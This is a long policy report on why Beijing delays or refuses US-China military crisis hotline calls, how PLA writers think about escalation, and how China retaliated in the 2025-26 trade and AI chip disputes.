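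The presidential line's known record is no better. Clinton had to wait days to reach Jiang in 1999, and Bush reportedly failed to reach him in 2001, although the line existed both times. Biden and Xi spoke days before Pelosi landed in Taiwan, but aides normally arrange such calls in advance.

### Gaps in the record

Nearly all of this evidence comes from American officials, who remember their own unanswered calls. Outsiders know much less about how often Chinese officials have called, or how quickly Americans responded. Haenle also says that incidents the two militaries settle quietly never make the news. If so, a list of famous crises will make the hotlines look worse than they are.

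Some failures to talk happened outside emergencies. In 2021 Austin tried three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Chinese media said Austin had ignored protocol by not asking for Wei, the defense minister. The Pentagon had a reason to prefer Xu, who ranked above Wei on the commission. An argument about who should talk to whom differs from a refusal to discuss a crisis, and the two governments could settle it before a crisis.

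Routine contact also declined before the worst failures. Haenle reports that the two militaries held 41 exchanges in 2014 but fewer than 20 a year during Trump's first term. By 2022, officers who needed to reach each other had fewer recent meetings to draw on.

### Japan, South Korea and India

China's neighbors have also had trouble getting quick answers from Beijing, although India has done better through its local commanders.

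Japan and China began operating a communication system for their ships and aircraft in 2018, after about a decade of negotiation, and opened a line between their defense ministries in 2023. Relations worsened sharply in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for Japan to use force. On December 6, fighters from the Chinese carrier *Liaoning* twice locked their radar onto Japanese fighters near Okinawa, a step pilots can take before firing a missile.

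Japanese media reported that Chinese officials had not answered when Tokyo tried to contact them over the hotline. The Japanese government's spokesman would not confirm this. Beijing released a recording of a Chinese warship radioing a Japanese one that flight training was about to start. Tokyo acknowledged the message but said it lacked the time and location details needed for safety. The ships could therefore communicate by radio, as they could during the drone incident, but this did not keep the aircraft apart.

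The dispute was still bitter a year later. At a press conference on November 26, 2026, China's defense ministry accused Japan of stirring up trouble in the South China Sea, according to 中国军网's Chinese-language transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

South Korea's defense ministry opened its hotline to Beijing on December 31, 2015. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon six days later. Seoul asked for a call between the defense ministers, but Beijing did not agree. The South Korean and Chinese presidents did not speak until February 5, a month after the test. Nobody was accusing the Chinese military of anything, so Beijing's reluctance to talk extends beyond incidents involving its own forces.

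India has had faster responses from China. In June 2020, 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died in hand-to-hand fighting in the Galwan Valley, on the two countries' disputed border. Generals from both armies met soon afterward, and China released ten captured Indian soldiers within three days. By August 2021 the armies had six hotlines between local commanders along the border. China's defense ministry said in November 2026 that the two countries were still talking through meetings between generals and other channels, according to China Military Online (中国军网).

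The Galwan case shows that Chinese officers can negotiate within days of a deadly clash. They were negotiating with a commander across a known border about prisoners and positions that both sides could identify. But talks between commanders earlier that month had not prevented the clash, and the two sides did not settle the last of that year's standoffs until late 2024.

### The line to Moscow

American expectations of hotlines come largely from the one with the Soviet Union, which opened in August 1963. It carried text rather than voice so each side would have time to read a message carefully before replying. Operators in the two capitals sent test messages around the clock.

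American and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in a major crisis in June 1967, nearly four years after it opened. During that month's war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, they exchanged about 20 messages, some of which explained what the American fleet in the Mediterranean was doing. Freeman and McFarland say the two governments used the line dozens of times over the Cold War. In 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises".

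This history is a reason not to dismiss a new hotline after a few years of little use. But the Defense Telephone Link is now 18 years old, and years of successful test calls have not led Chinese leaders to use it in a crisis. A hotline did work with the Soviet Union, which was also a secretive one-party state, so secrecy and central control don't make a working hotline impossible.

Text may still suit Beijing better than voice, because officials can circulate a written message and agree on an answer, while a general on the phone has to respond on the spot. Text would not prevent an outright refusal like Wei's in 2023, but it could at least deliver the American explanation to Chinese officials without waiting for them to agree to a call.

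### Military talks since the freeze

The U.S. and Chinese militaries rebuilt their contacts slowly after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. In January 2024 they held two days of defense policy talks at the Pentagon, their first formal in-person meeting since January 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. The presidents had also promised contact between theater commanders, who run operations in a region. China-US Focus noted that this had still not happened seven months later. The first call between theater commanders took place in September 2024.

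A specialist at the Asia Society told Semafor that a hotline between regional commands would be a positive but limited step, because anything Chinese officers say needs approval from Beijing. India's experience suggests that commanders can still settle practical matters, at least where troops face each other.

In November 2024, Defense Minister Dong Jun declined to meet Austin, the first breakdown in military talks in a year, according to Robertson (2024) in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*.

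The second Trump administration took up the same project. In early November 2025, after meeting Dong, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland called this a ritual unlikely to have much practical effect. At an event in July 2026, Pentagon official Alvaro Smith described military communication as "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026) in Stars and Stripes. At the same event, the Chinese ambassador listed Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system and its right to development as red lines.

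Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but did not sign it then. Wu reported that the two governments announced the agreement alongside the AI incident channel.

Officials then met in Washington on November 2–3. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), based on a Pentagon statement, says that Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's international cooperation office. They discussed adding channels and communicating faster. The Pentagon called the working group annual, but the Chinese ministry said this was its fourth meeting, according to Global Times (2026). If that count starts in 2020, the group has met about once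 every year and a half. It was apparently dormant for part of that time, since DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist* (2024) said the two sides were still planning a crisis communication group.

Divisions within the Trump administration may be delaying the memorandum. In mid-November the Russian journalist Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that these divisions were slowing the talks. The sources said negotiators were trying to reach an agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

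The presidents met there on November 19. That day Xi called for establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Naval officers from the two countries met in Shanghai that week. They reviewed how well both sides had followed the 2014 rules of behavior and discussed possible improvements, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They had also met in Hawaii in May, so these meetings were regular again.

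By December 5, 2026, neither government had announced that the militaries had signed the memorandum. When a reporter asked at the November 26 press conference whether China would welcome a visit by the American defense secretary, the ministry's spokesperson did not answer the question, but said that the two militaries were in regular contact and that relations were generally stable. Neither government has said whether the memorandum would shorten the 48-hour window or let the person who picks up the phone reply.

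## Why does Beijing delay or refuse crisis talks?

Chinese and American researchers have proposed at least six reasons why Beijing answers late or not at all in a crisis. None fits every case. A delay of hours or a day usually looks like the time senior leaders need to decide what to say, while silences of weeks or months look more like punishment. Another common explanation, that Beijing thinks hotlines make American forces bolder, explains its general coolness toward crisis agreements better than it explains any particular unanswered call. The reason matters for an AI incident channel because better procedures can shorten a delay but cannot overcome a decision to stay silent.

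Outsiders have to infer most of Beijing's reasons for delaying or refusing crisis talks. Swaine warns in *China's Assertive Behavior* that there is very little detailed, reliable information about how Chinese leaders make decisions in a crisis. Researchers rely instead on publications by Chinese officers and scholars, interviews with a few of them, and Beijing's actions.

### Six explanations

The best-known explanation is that Beijing sees crisis hotlines as seatbelts for speeders, which would make American crews feel safer and so take more risks near China. According to Freeman and McFarland, experts on China say its leaders think codes of conduct legitimize the operations they want to stop. Chinese writers make the same argument. In *Challenges Ahead in Crisis Management* (2024), Zhang Tuosheng, a researcher at the Grandview Institution in Beijing, says China fears that American "guardrails"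 would serve as an "insurance policy" for more pressure. Zhang adds that Chinese and American forces have confronted each other only near China, whereas Soviet and American forces did so all over the world. If this explanation is right, one would expect Beijing to refuse to discuss American ships and planes off its coast but be willing to discuss incidents elsewhere.

A simpler explanation is that nobody may speak until the leadership has decided. If so, Beijing should answer after a delay. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which information moves down more easily than up, and in which a junior official who talks to foreigners risks accusations of foreign influence. *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (Johnston 2016) helps explain why the decision can take days. Chinese experts complained that agencies sent problems to the top without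 working out options. The leaders then had to debate what was at stake and whether to trust the information before they could choose. The Central Military Commission also takes no direction from the civilian cabinet, so the foreign ministry cannot settle anything that involves the military.

Beijing may also stay silent to punish the other side or gain leverage. In that case, we would expect it to announce the silence, maintain it after it has plainly settled its position, and end it when relations improve or the other side makes a concession. Some Chinese texts recommend the tactic. Johnston cites Wang Yong, of the PLA's National Defense University, who suggests that suspending diplomatic ties can occasionally be useful in a crisis. Johnston also finds that Beijing prefers its opponent to accept responsibility before Beijing helps calm the crisis.

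Beijing may also refuse talks because it does not think there is a crisis. A textbook for senior officers, the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020), defines a military crisis by a threat to major strategic interests, uncertainty combined with little time to act, and a fairly large risk of war. An incident can alarm Washington without meeting that standard. Chinese analysts call some sudden incidents "quasi-crises", and Johnston notes that they put the 2001 EP-3 collision in this group. Contributors to a volume edited by Kamphausen (2023) conclude that such differences over what counts as a crisis could make crises harder to resolve quickly. David Santoro, whose chapter Asia Times republished in shortened form, considers the prospects for joint crisis management poor for this reason. If this explanation is right, Beijing should accept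 talks when it fears war.

Some Chinese strategists think uncertainty helps the weaker side. Many of the experts Johnston studied assumed China was weaker than the United States and that secrecy would lead Americans to overestimate it. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who says the imbalance of power keeps China from being as open as the United States, and Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who says Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. On this view, China should become more willing to talk as it catches up.

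Finally, Beijing may regard talks about rules as a distraction from the policies that cause crises. Zhang (2025), in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, says China cannot accept the United States creating a crisis and then demanding to manage it, and gives Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as the example. Joel Wuthnow observes in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* (Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow) that American negotiators often want concrete steps, while Chinese negotiators care more about agreement on principles. If this explains Beijing's reluctance, Beijing will probably set political conditions for talks, or answer the phone and talk about Taiwan.

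### What the cases show

Many of the known cases fit more than one explanation. The more useful ones are those that an explanation gets wrong.

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines embolden American forces | EP-3, 2001 | Belgrade bombing, 1999; balloon, 2023 |
| Leaders have not decided | *Impeccable*, 2009 | Pelosi's visit, 2022; balloon, 2023 |
| Silence is punishment or leverage | Belgrade bombing, 1999; Pelosi's visit, 2022 | North Korean nuclear test, 2016 |
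| Beijing sees no crisis | Milley's call, 2020 | Pelosi's visit, 2022 |
| Uncertainty helps the weaker side | Unannounced fleet near Taiwan, 2026 | Messages about Vietnam, 1965 |
| Rules distract from causes | Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Border talks with India, 2020 |

The balloon incident best distinguishes these explanations. A call about a Chinese balloon that had just crossed the United States would not have helped American ships operate near China, so the seatbelt argument hardly applies. Beijing had also decided against talking, since its defense minister declined the call and the ministry later gave reasons. The remaining explanations are that Beijing was punishing Washington or that it considered the emergency over once the balloon came down. The ministry's complaint about the "atmosphere" suggests punishment, though embarrassment may also have contributed.

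Freeman and McFarland contrast the balloon with October 2020, when Beijing feared an American attack and welcomed General Milley's call. They infer that the two governments disagree about what counts as a real crisis. But Beijing plainly considered Pelosi's visit a crisis, as Zhang calls it. China fired missiles over Taiwan, and its military leaders still did not take American calls. Both cases make sense if Beijing talks when it wants reassurance and stays silent when it is applying pressure. That would be discouraging for American officials, who most want to talk when China is applying pressure.

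In the *Impeccable* case, the two militaries spoke about a day after the confrontation. If Chinese officers had refused to talk because they objected to American surveillance, they would still have objected the next day. Slow decision-making explains the delay better. It is also consistent with South Korea's month-long wait in 2016, when American operations were not the issue and Beijing had no obvious reason to punish Seoul, though Beijing may not have wanted to discuss North Korea with the South.

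Jiang Zemin may have kept President Clinton waiting after the Belgrade bombing because he was slow to settle on a position, but it is at least as likely that he wanted Washington to apologize first. Fear of encouraging American patrols cannot explain the delay, since the bombing took place thousands of miles from China.

India's experience shows that Chinese officers can talk soon after a deadly clash. Johnston suggests that in a territorial dispute, Beijing may decline to start high-level talks with a government that claims none of the territory, to show that it considers that government's involvement illegitimate. This might be one reason China treats India differently, since India claims land on the Himalayan border, whereas the United States claims nothing in the South China Sea. Japan is a partial exception, since Chinese officials reportedly did not answer its hotline in December 2025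 even though it has its own territorial dispute with China.

Weakness is the least convincing explanation for why Beijing doesn't answer crisis calls. China was far weaker in 1965 than it is today, and it still told Washington in some detail what it would do if American troops entered North Vietnam. In 1996 its diplomats assured American officials in person that the exercises near Taiwan were not the start of an attack. A general can also take a call without revealing anything. Weakness may explain a separate problem, Beijing's secrecy about its weapons and plans.

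Chinese officials' complaint about root causes seems to affect what they say more than whether they talk. They kept negotiating crisis rules in 2020, after quarrels over COVID-19, the expulsion of American journalists and the closure of China's consulate in Houston. They would be unlikely to do that if they thought the rules were worthless.

### What Chinese experts mean by crisis management

Chinese experts know the standard advice to keep talking, and most agree with it. Johnston traces how it reached them. In the early 1990s Hu Ping, a PLA senior colonel, compiled a list of dos and don'ts, mostly from American research. Some officers complained that it was too "Western", but Chinese scholars kept citing it. By 2007 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a Beijing think tank with ties to PLA intelligence had agreed on a similar list. Under that list, governments should communicate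 clearly and constantly, pursue limited goals, restrain themselves even when provoked, issue no ultimatums, and let the opponent back down without losing face. Chinese writing on crises routinely repeats these principles.

However, the same experts often exempt the subjects most likely to cause a crisis. Johnston found authors who ruled out compromise on territory, national unity or national dignity. Two of them argued that the usual principles no longer apply once a crisis threatens China's "core interests". China's past behavior is consistent with these views. In a dataset of international crises, Johnston found that violence was China's main response in 50 percent of the crises that were mainly over territory, and in 33 percent of the others. But the data end in 2007, and the last Chinese crisis they cover is the one over Taiwan in 1995–96.

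Other beliefs also hinder talks. Many Chinese officials and scholars consider their country uniquely peaceful. Johnston draws on social psychology to argue that such a belief makes people less able to see how threatening their own side looks. He notes that belief in American exceptionalism could make this problem worse. Chinese leaders also want to appear morally right, partly for their own public, which makes it harder to treat a dispute as negotiable.

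*Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, by Zhang, gives the fullest Chinese account of how this behavior has changed. Zhang distinguishes military confrontation, in which a government is ready to fight to get its way, from crisis management, in which it protects its interests while trying to prevent a war. Successful crisis management usually avoids the worst outcome but leaves the dispute unresolved. Zhang counts ten conflicts involving China during the Cold War. China chose confrontation alone in five and combined it with crisis management in the other five, including Korea. Writing in 2011, Zhang found that China had taken part in no foreign military conflict since the Cold War ended.

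Zhang calls the newer approach "fighting without breaking", which means competing hard with an opponent while avoiding armed conflict. It still leaves plenty of room for force. Amanda Hsiao points out in her commentary with Cho and Wuthnow that Zhang counts the 1996 missile tests near Taiwan as effective crisis management. Chen Xiancai, a Taiwan specialist at Xiamen University, goes further, writing that escalation is often the only effective way to resolve a conflict. When an American official proposes "crisis management", probably meaning that tensions should be reduced first, a Chinese official may accept the term and still intend to raise the pressure before talking.

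The 2020 textbook says that governments should generally not cut communication channels except in extreme circumstances, and that communication matters most at the most dangerous moments. It lists hotlines, special envoys and unofficial dialogue among the ways to prevent a crisis. It also warns against mistaking an isolated incident for a deliberate plot, and tells decision-makers to lower their goals decisively when they meet serious resistance. In August 2022, Beijing did roughly the opposite of what the textbook advises about communication channels.

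The same chapter describes how to profit from a crisis. A government can use the confusion to act, carry out plans it has had no chance to introduce, or shift political pressure at home. The chapter's examples are the stationing of American troops in Central Asia and the Middle East after September 11, 2001, and China's decision in 2008 to send naval escorts to the waters off Somalia. If deterrence fails, it recommends moderate fighting to frighten the enemy and prevent a larger war. It calls crisis management an art of compromise, but also says China should end a crisis at the moment that suits China best. An officer could cite the chapter to justify either answering an American call at once or delaying the answer to keep Washington worried.

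### How PLA writers think about escalation

"War control" is the PLA's term for shaping how a conflict starts, grows and ends. Its advocates think a credible threat to escalate can keep a war short, because the enemy will see that only backing down can stop China from using decisive force. Johnston describes a ladder of eight signals from the 2015 edition of the National Defense University's strategy textbook. The first five are public threats, weapons preparations, publicized exercises, troop movements and higher alert levels. The sixth is an attack on the adversary's information systems, followed by weapons tests and disruption of the adversary's military movements, and finally by limited attacks as warnings.

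Johnston considers the higher alert levels and every step above them especially dangerous, because the other side would probably see a dramatic change in Chinese policy. PLA writers also expect to disrupt an enemy's networks early in a conflict, which seems odd to Americans. An American commander who finds Chinese hackers in the system may therefore assume that a major attack is coming. Chinese specialists tend to think cyberattacks are very hard to trace, which could make them bolder, while American specialists are more confident that they can identify the attacker and so retaliate.

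Kaufman and Hartnett (2016) studied these ideas more systematically for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American defense research organization. For *Managing Conflict*, they read more than two dozen PLA writings, most published since 2008, to see how PLA writers thought conflicts begin, escalate and end, leaving out nuclear war. They found that PLA writers had written a great deal about controlling escalation and were paying growing attention to accidental wars. The writings fairly consistently described five stages: crisis, military crisis, armed conflict, local war and total war.

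Kaufman and Hartnett worry most about the middle of this range, which some PLA authors call "quasi-war". By then, troops are already operating, both to settle the crisis and to prepare to win a war if one comes. PLA authors do not specify where quasi-war ends and war begins, or how an outsider could tell a limited operation from the first day of a campaign. Some recommend strikes as a form of deterrence before war, and some want the PLA to seize the initiative with early, even preemptive, attacks. The PLA could therefore intend a small strike as a warning, and the enemy could take it as the start of a war. Some authors also consider cyber and space attacks less escalatory than conventional ones. That view would suit MAIM, whose milder steps rely on cyberattacks, but only if Washington shared it.

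PLA writers publish partly to teach students and to argue with each other, and Kaufman and Hartnett could not tell how far these ideas had entered war plans. They also did not know whether the PLA writers believed that China's own actions could start an accidental war. In the texts studied, the writers discuss accidental escalation in general but never connect it to the early attacks that some of them recommend. They write little about how China should fight a war it had not prepared for, because they mostly assume that a country can choose when to enter one.

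Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel studied Chinese views on nuclear escalation in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), using Chinese sources and interviews with Chinese strategists. The strategists doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, and expected this to deter both sides from using nuclear weapons at all. They were therefore fairly confident that a conventional war with the United States would not turn nuclear. Cunningham and Fravel worry that this confidence could lead Beijing to miss the ways such a war might still escalate. They found that American strategists worry more about a conventional war turning nuclear but are more confident that they could limit a nuclear war.

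This may help to explain why hotline calls to Beijing have gone unanswered. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline when each feared a surprise nuclear attack. A Chinese strategist who thinks a collision at sea will not lead to nuclear war has less reason to talk quickly. But Cunningham and Fravel wrote before satellite images revealed China's large new missile silo fields in 2021, and Chinese views may have changed as the arsenal has grown.

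### Centralization and the purges

Before Xi, Chinese experts blamed slow decisions on too many decision-makers. The Standing Committee looked for consensus, and a national security group that the party created in 2000 failed to coordinate the agencies. PLA scholars proposed a stronger body with its own staff for intelligence and crisis planning. In 2013 the party set up the Central National Security Commission, chaired by Xi, which reportedly resembles some of those proposals. But in 2015 Johnston's Chinese contacts said it was neither fully staffed nor making decisions. Since then, outsiders have learned little about its role in crises.

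The hotline record shows no sign that Xi's dominance has sped up China's decisions, though in principle a dominant leader can decide faster than a committee. The longest known silence between the two militaries came in 2022, after Xi had been in power for nearly a decade. But that silence, which was over Taiwan, may have been the result of a quick decision, so the record is weak evidence of how long Xi takes to decide.

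Zhang wrote that Chinese crisis decisions suffered during the Cultural Revolution, when Mao made the final choices alone, and improved as collective institutions took over. Hsiao noted in late 2022 that decision-making was moving back toward one-man rule while China's relations with other powers worsened, and expected Beijing to be more confrontational as a result. Sungmin Cho, in the same collection, doubted that many officials would dare give Xi honest feedback on the harm done by aggressive diplomacy. Cho's view is an informed guess, because nobody outside Xi's circle knows what his advisers tell him.

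The purges strengthen this explanation. In June 2024 the party expelled Wei Fenghe, who as defense minister had refused the call about the balloon, and his successor Li Shangfu, accusing both of corruption. In October 2025 it expelled General He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Admiral Miao Hua, who had overseen political work in the PLA. The August 2026 removals left Xi with only one general on the commission.

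These removals probably make it harder for bad news to reach the top, though the evidence so far is circumstantial. An officer whose drone or software has caused an accident already has reasons to shade the report, as the EP-3 case suggested. After seeing several superiors removed, that officer might be even less willing to admit a mistake. The commission also has fewer experienced commanders who could question a doubtful report, and it has lost people who knew their American counterparts. In 2022, Wuthnow was already worried that few of the commission's new members had dealt with American officials.

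The effect could be smaller than it looks. Beijing's public charges were mostly about corruption and disloyalty, and officers may not expect the same treatment for honestly reporting an accident. Discipline inspectors also give Xi information from outside the normal chain of command, although they are better placed to uncover bribery than to reconstruct a collision. On paper, the PLA has tried to get news to the top faster. Johnston describes contingency plans from 2006 that let some units skip a level of command when they report a crisis. He also describes an emergency office at headquarters, staffed around the clock, so someone could receive a message at any hour, whether or not they were allowed to reply.

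### Chinese calls for faster channels

Some Chinese experts want the hotlines to work better. In his 2025 article, Zhang admits that high-level hotlines have not been effective in crises. He wants the two presidents, defense ministries and foreign ministries to use them more often and with less advance notice, before and during a crisis, so that officials can quickly explain their intentions. He also proposes that the two countries notify each other of ballistic missile launches and resume talks between their joint staffs. Johnston's contacts in China suggested direct links between the departments that run military operations, and joint risk-reduction centers.

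These experts' proposals differ in part from American ones. Zhang thinks preventing crises matters more than controlling them, and he wants Washington to help prevent them by opposing independence for Taiwan. An American negotiator could accept his plan for shorter notice and reject the rest, but Beijing might not offer the parts separately.

It is also unclear how much influence such experts have. Wuthnow notes that the experts who favor hotlines are mostly civilians, and doubts that PLA commanders share their outlook. He thinks Chinese officials would give little attention to their proposals for practical links without a political agreement first. He said in 2022 that progress would require China's military leaders to support it, both sides to be willing to see how they provoke each other, and both presidents to make it a priority. Xi's call in November 2026 for crisis communication mechanisms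 suggests that presidential support now exists, at least on the Chinese side. It is harder to say who would provide the military's support, because so few generals remain on the Central Military Commission.

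## How does Beijing retaliate in disputes over chips and cyberspace?

Disputes over chips and hacking are the closest precedents for a crisis over AI, because they involve much of the same technology and many of the same companies. In 2025 Beijing answered American tariffs and chip controls within days, partly by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs, and then settled. In 2026 it protested against new accusations and chip rules but kept talking. Its known responses in cyberspace have mostly been denials and counteraccusations. These disputes support the assumption that China limits its retaliation, at least when it uses economic tools, but they give less support to the assumption that Beijing understands American actions as Washington intends them.

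### The trade war of 2025

American export controls limit China's access to the advanced chips that train AI and to the machines that make them. China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. The Egmont Institute's *Hall of Mirrors* reports that China dominates the mining and processing of nearly all rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in chips, electric vehicles and weapons. When the Biden administration tightened chip controls in December 2024, Beijing immediately banned exports of several metals to the United States, according to *China's Long Economic War* (Liu 2025).

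President Trump took office the next month. Oman Observer's *Trump's trade war with China in 2025* (2025) gives the dates of most of the steps that followed:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| February 1–4 | Imposes a 10% tariff | Puts tariffs of 10–15% on selected goods and restricts exports of five metals |
| March 3–4 | Doubles the tariff to 20% | Puts 10–15% on $21 billion of farm goods and restricts 25 American firms |
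| April 2–4 | Announces a further 34% | Matches the 34% and restricts exports of some rare earths |
| April 8–11 | Raises the 34% to 84%, then 125% | Matches both increases |
| May 10–12 | Cuts its total from 145% to 30% | Cuts its tariff from 125% to 10% |
| August 8 | Starts licensing sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip | Continues talks on rare earths |
| September 29 | Extends export controls to companies owned by listed firms | |
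| October 9 | | Greatly widens its rare-earth controls |
| October 10 | Threatens another 100% tariff and controls on critical software from November 1 | Announces port fees and investigates the chip company Qualcomm |
| October 30 | Agrees to a truce | Agrees to a truce |

China's first response was quick but small. Seconds after the February tariff took effect, Beijing announced tariffs on about 80 American products, an antitrust investigation of Google and new mineral controls, according to The Japan Times (2025). The newspaper considered this more cautious than China's behavior in Trump's first term, when Beijing matched or nearly matched American tariffs.

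In April Beijing matched Trump's increases percentage point for percentage point and added the rare-earth controls. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) judged this more forceful than anything China had done in the trade war of 2018–20. When Beijing raised its tariff to 125 percent on April 11, it also signaled to Washington that it would stop there and ignore any further American increases. Beijing gave up little by promising this, because tariffs that high would already have ended most trade.

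Beijing soon used its rare-earth controls to loosen US controls on chips. In April the Trump administration had required a license for sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful so it could sell it in China. In August the administration began granting licenses as part of talks on rare earths. Rare earths were not the only reason for the change. The Egmont Institute notes that the US Treasury was also to receive 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

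### Two rules in ten days

After talks in Madrid in mid-September, both governments seemed to have agreed not to escalate. On September 29, the US Commerce Department issued the "affiliates rule", which took effect immediately, according to the Atlantic Council. The department keeps a list of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a license, and the new rule extended this restriction to any company at least half owned by listed ones.

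On October 9 China announced rare-earth controls that the Egmont Institute says copied American chip controls "almost to the letter". The Chinese controls had their own 50 percent ownership rule and special scrutiny for advanced logic and memory chips. They also applied to goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Under China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign factory could need Beijing's permission to export parts for AI hardware.

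Beijing copied the form of the American controls but exceeded their scale, because its new rules would have affected manufacturers in every country. U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called China's October controls a "power grab", while China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said it was only refining its export control system. MOFCOM also complained that the United States had introduced a series of new restrictions in the 20 days after the Madrid talks, and that the affiliates rule alone affected thousands of Chinese companies. Beijing Review, a state magazine, says China had previously answered American measures with roughly equivalent ones, while Washington kept tightening its chip controls.

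The order of events fits China's account that it is responding to American measures. ICAS (2025), a Washington research institute, pairs each recent round of Chinese rare-earth controls with an American step shortly before it, and CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* finds that Chinese mineral controls have often followed American measures within days. But Washington restricts trade with China so often that almost any Chinese measure would follow an American one, and the steps in ICAS's earliest pair are about six months apart.

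The speed also suggests that Beijing prepared these measures in advance. Officials could hardly have designed February's package in seconds, and they probably began drafting October's long and technical rules before September 29. In *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, Kumar (2026) traces the legal basis for such measures to a 2015 national security law. Beijing seems to have prepared its retaliation in anticipation of American pressure, then waited for an American step before using it. The Egmont Institute suggests two other motives for the October controls, neither of which would have required an American provocation: to gain leverage before Trump and Xi met, and to discourage Chinese companies from moving production abroad.

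### How Beijing signaled that it would settle

Beijing left itself room to retreat. Some of the October controls were not due to take effect until November 8, after the planned meeting between Trump and Xi. On October 12, two days after Trump threatened the 100 percent tariff, MOFCOM said its controls were "not export bans" and it would approve all compliant applications for civilian use. It threatened "resolute measures" if Washington went ahead but did not say what they would be. On October 14 the ministry said China would fight to the end if the United States wanted to fight, but "the door is always open" for talks.

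The two governments disagree about whether Beijing warned Washington beforehand. According to SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, Greer said that the United States was "not notified" and that the Chinese "deferred" when American officials asked for a phone call. MOFCOM replied that it had notified Washington through the two countries' export control dialogue. Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"* asks whether the officials who received the notice had failed to tell Greer. The ministry did not address the deferred call, but said that working-level officials had met on October 13, four days after the announcement. The delay is roughly what one would expect from a government that wanted its threat to sink in before it negotiated.

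Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut its tariffs by ten percentage points, while China suspended the October controls and the retaliatory measures it had taken since March. The White House also said new general licenses amounted to the "de facto removal" of Chinese mineral controls imposed since 2023. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a smaller concession, in which China paused the October measures for a year and relaxed some licensing but kept its older control system.

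Each government therefore gave up something it had recently added, but Beijing kept the means to restore its controls quickly. A researcher at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the news site Domino Theory that China's rare earths and America's chips now created "mutual deterrence". RAND (2025) had concluded from the spring that brinkmanship over trade depends more on leaders' willingness to endure pain than on the pain itself.

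### Accusations and chip rules in 2026

The truce did not end Chinese retaliation. On August 5, 2026, China responded to a series of US Federal Communications Commission restrictions on telecom operators, routers, drones and other equipment. It tightened controls on drone exports to the United States and began a security review of imported printers and copiers. It also banned dealings with six American organizations that it accused of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang, where Washington accuses Beijing of serious human rights abuses. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the package "overall restrained" and threatened further measures if Washington added restrictions, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

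A month later the dispute moved to AI models. On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can reproduce some of the other model's abilities at much lower cost. The agencies said the companies had used unauthorized access, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Chan lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among those named.

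The Chinese foreign ministry told Washington the next day to stop making unfounded accusations. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. In effect, Beijing was saying that it would respond to accusations with statements and retaliate only if Washington imposed penalties.

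Less than two weeks later, senior officials from both countries negotiated for eight hours in New York, according to a Chinese commentator in 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Xi's visit to Washington then went ahead, and the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue and extended the trade truce by two months. The commentator sees nothing odd in this sequence, since Beijing could dispute the accusations and still negotiate. Both governments also made the talks easier by leaving out the hardest subjects. Greer said controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda.

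The next test was a set of new Commerce Department rules on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Data centers outside the United States now need American approval to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026). Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The chairman of the House committee on China said Chinese companies had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

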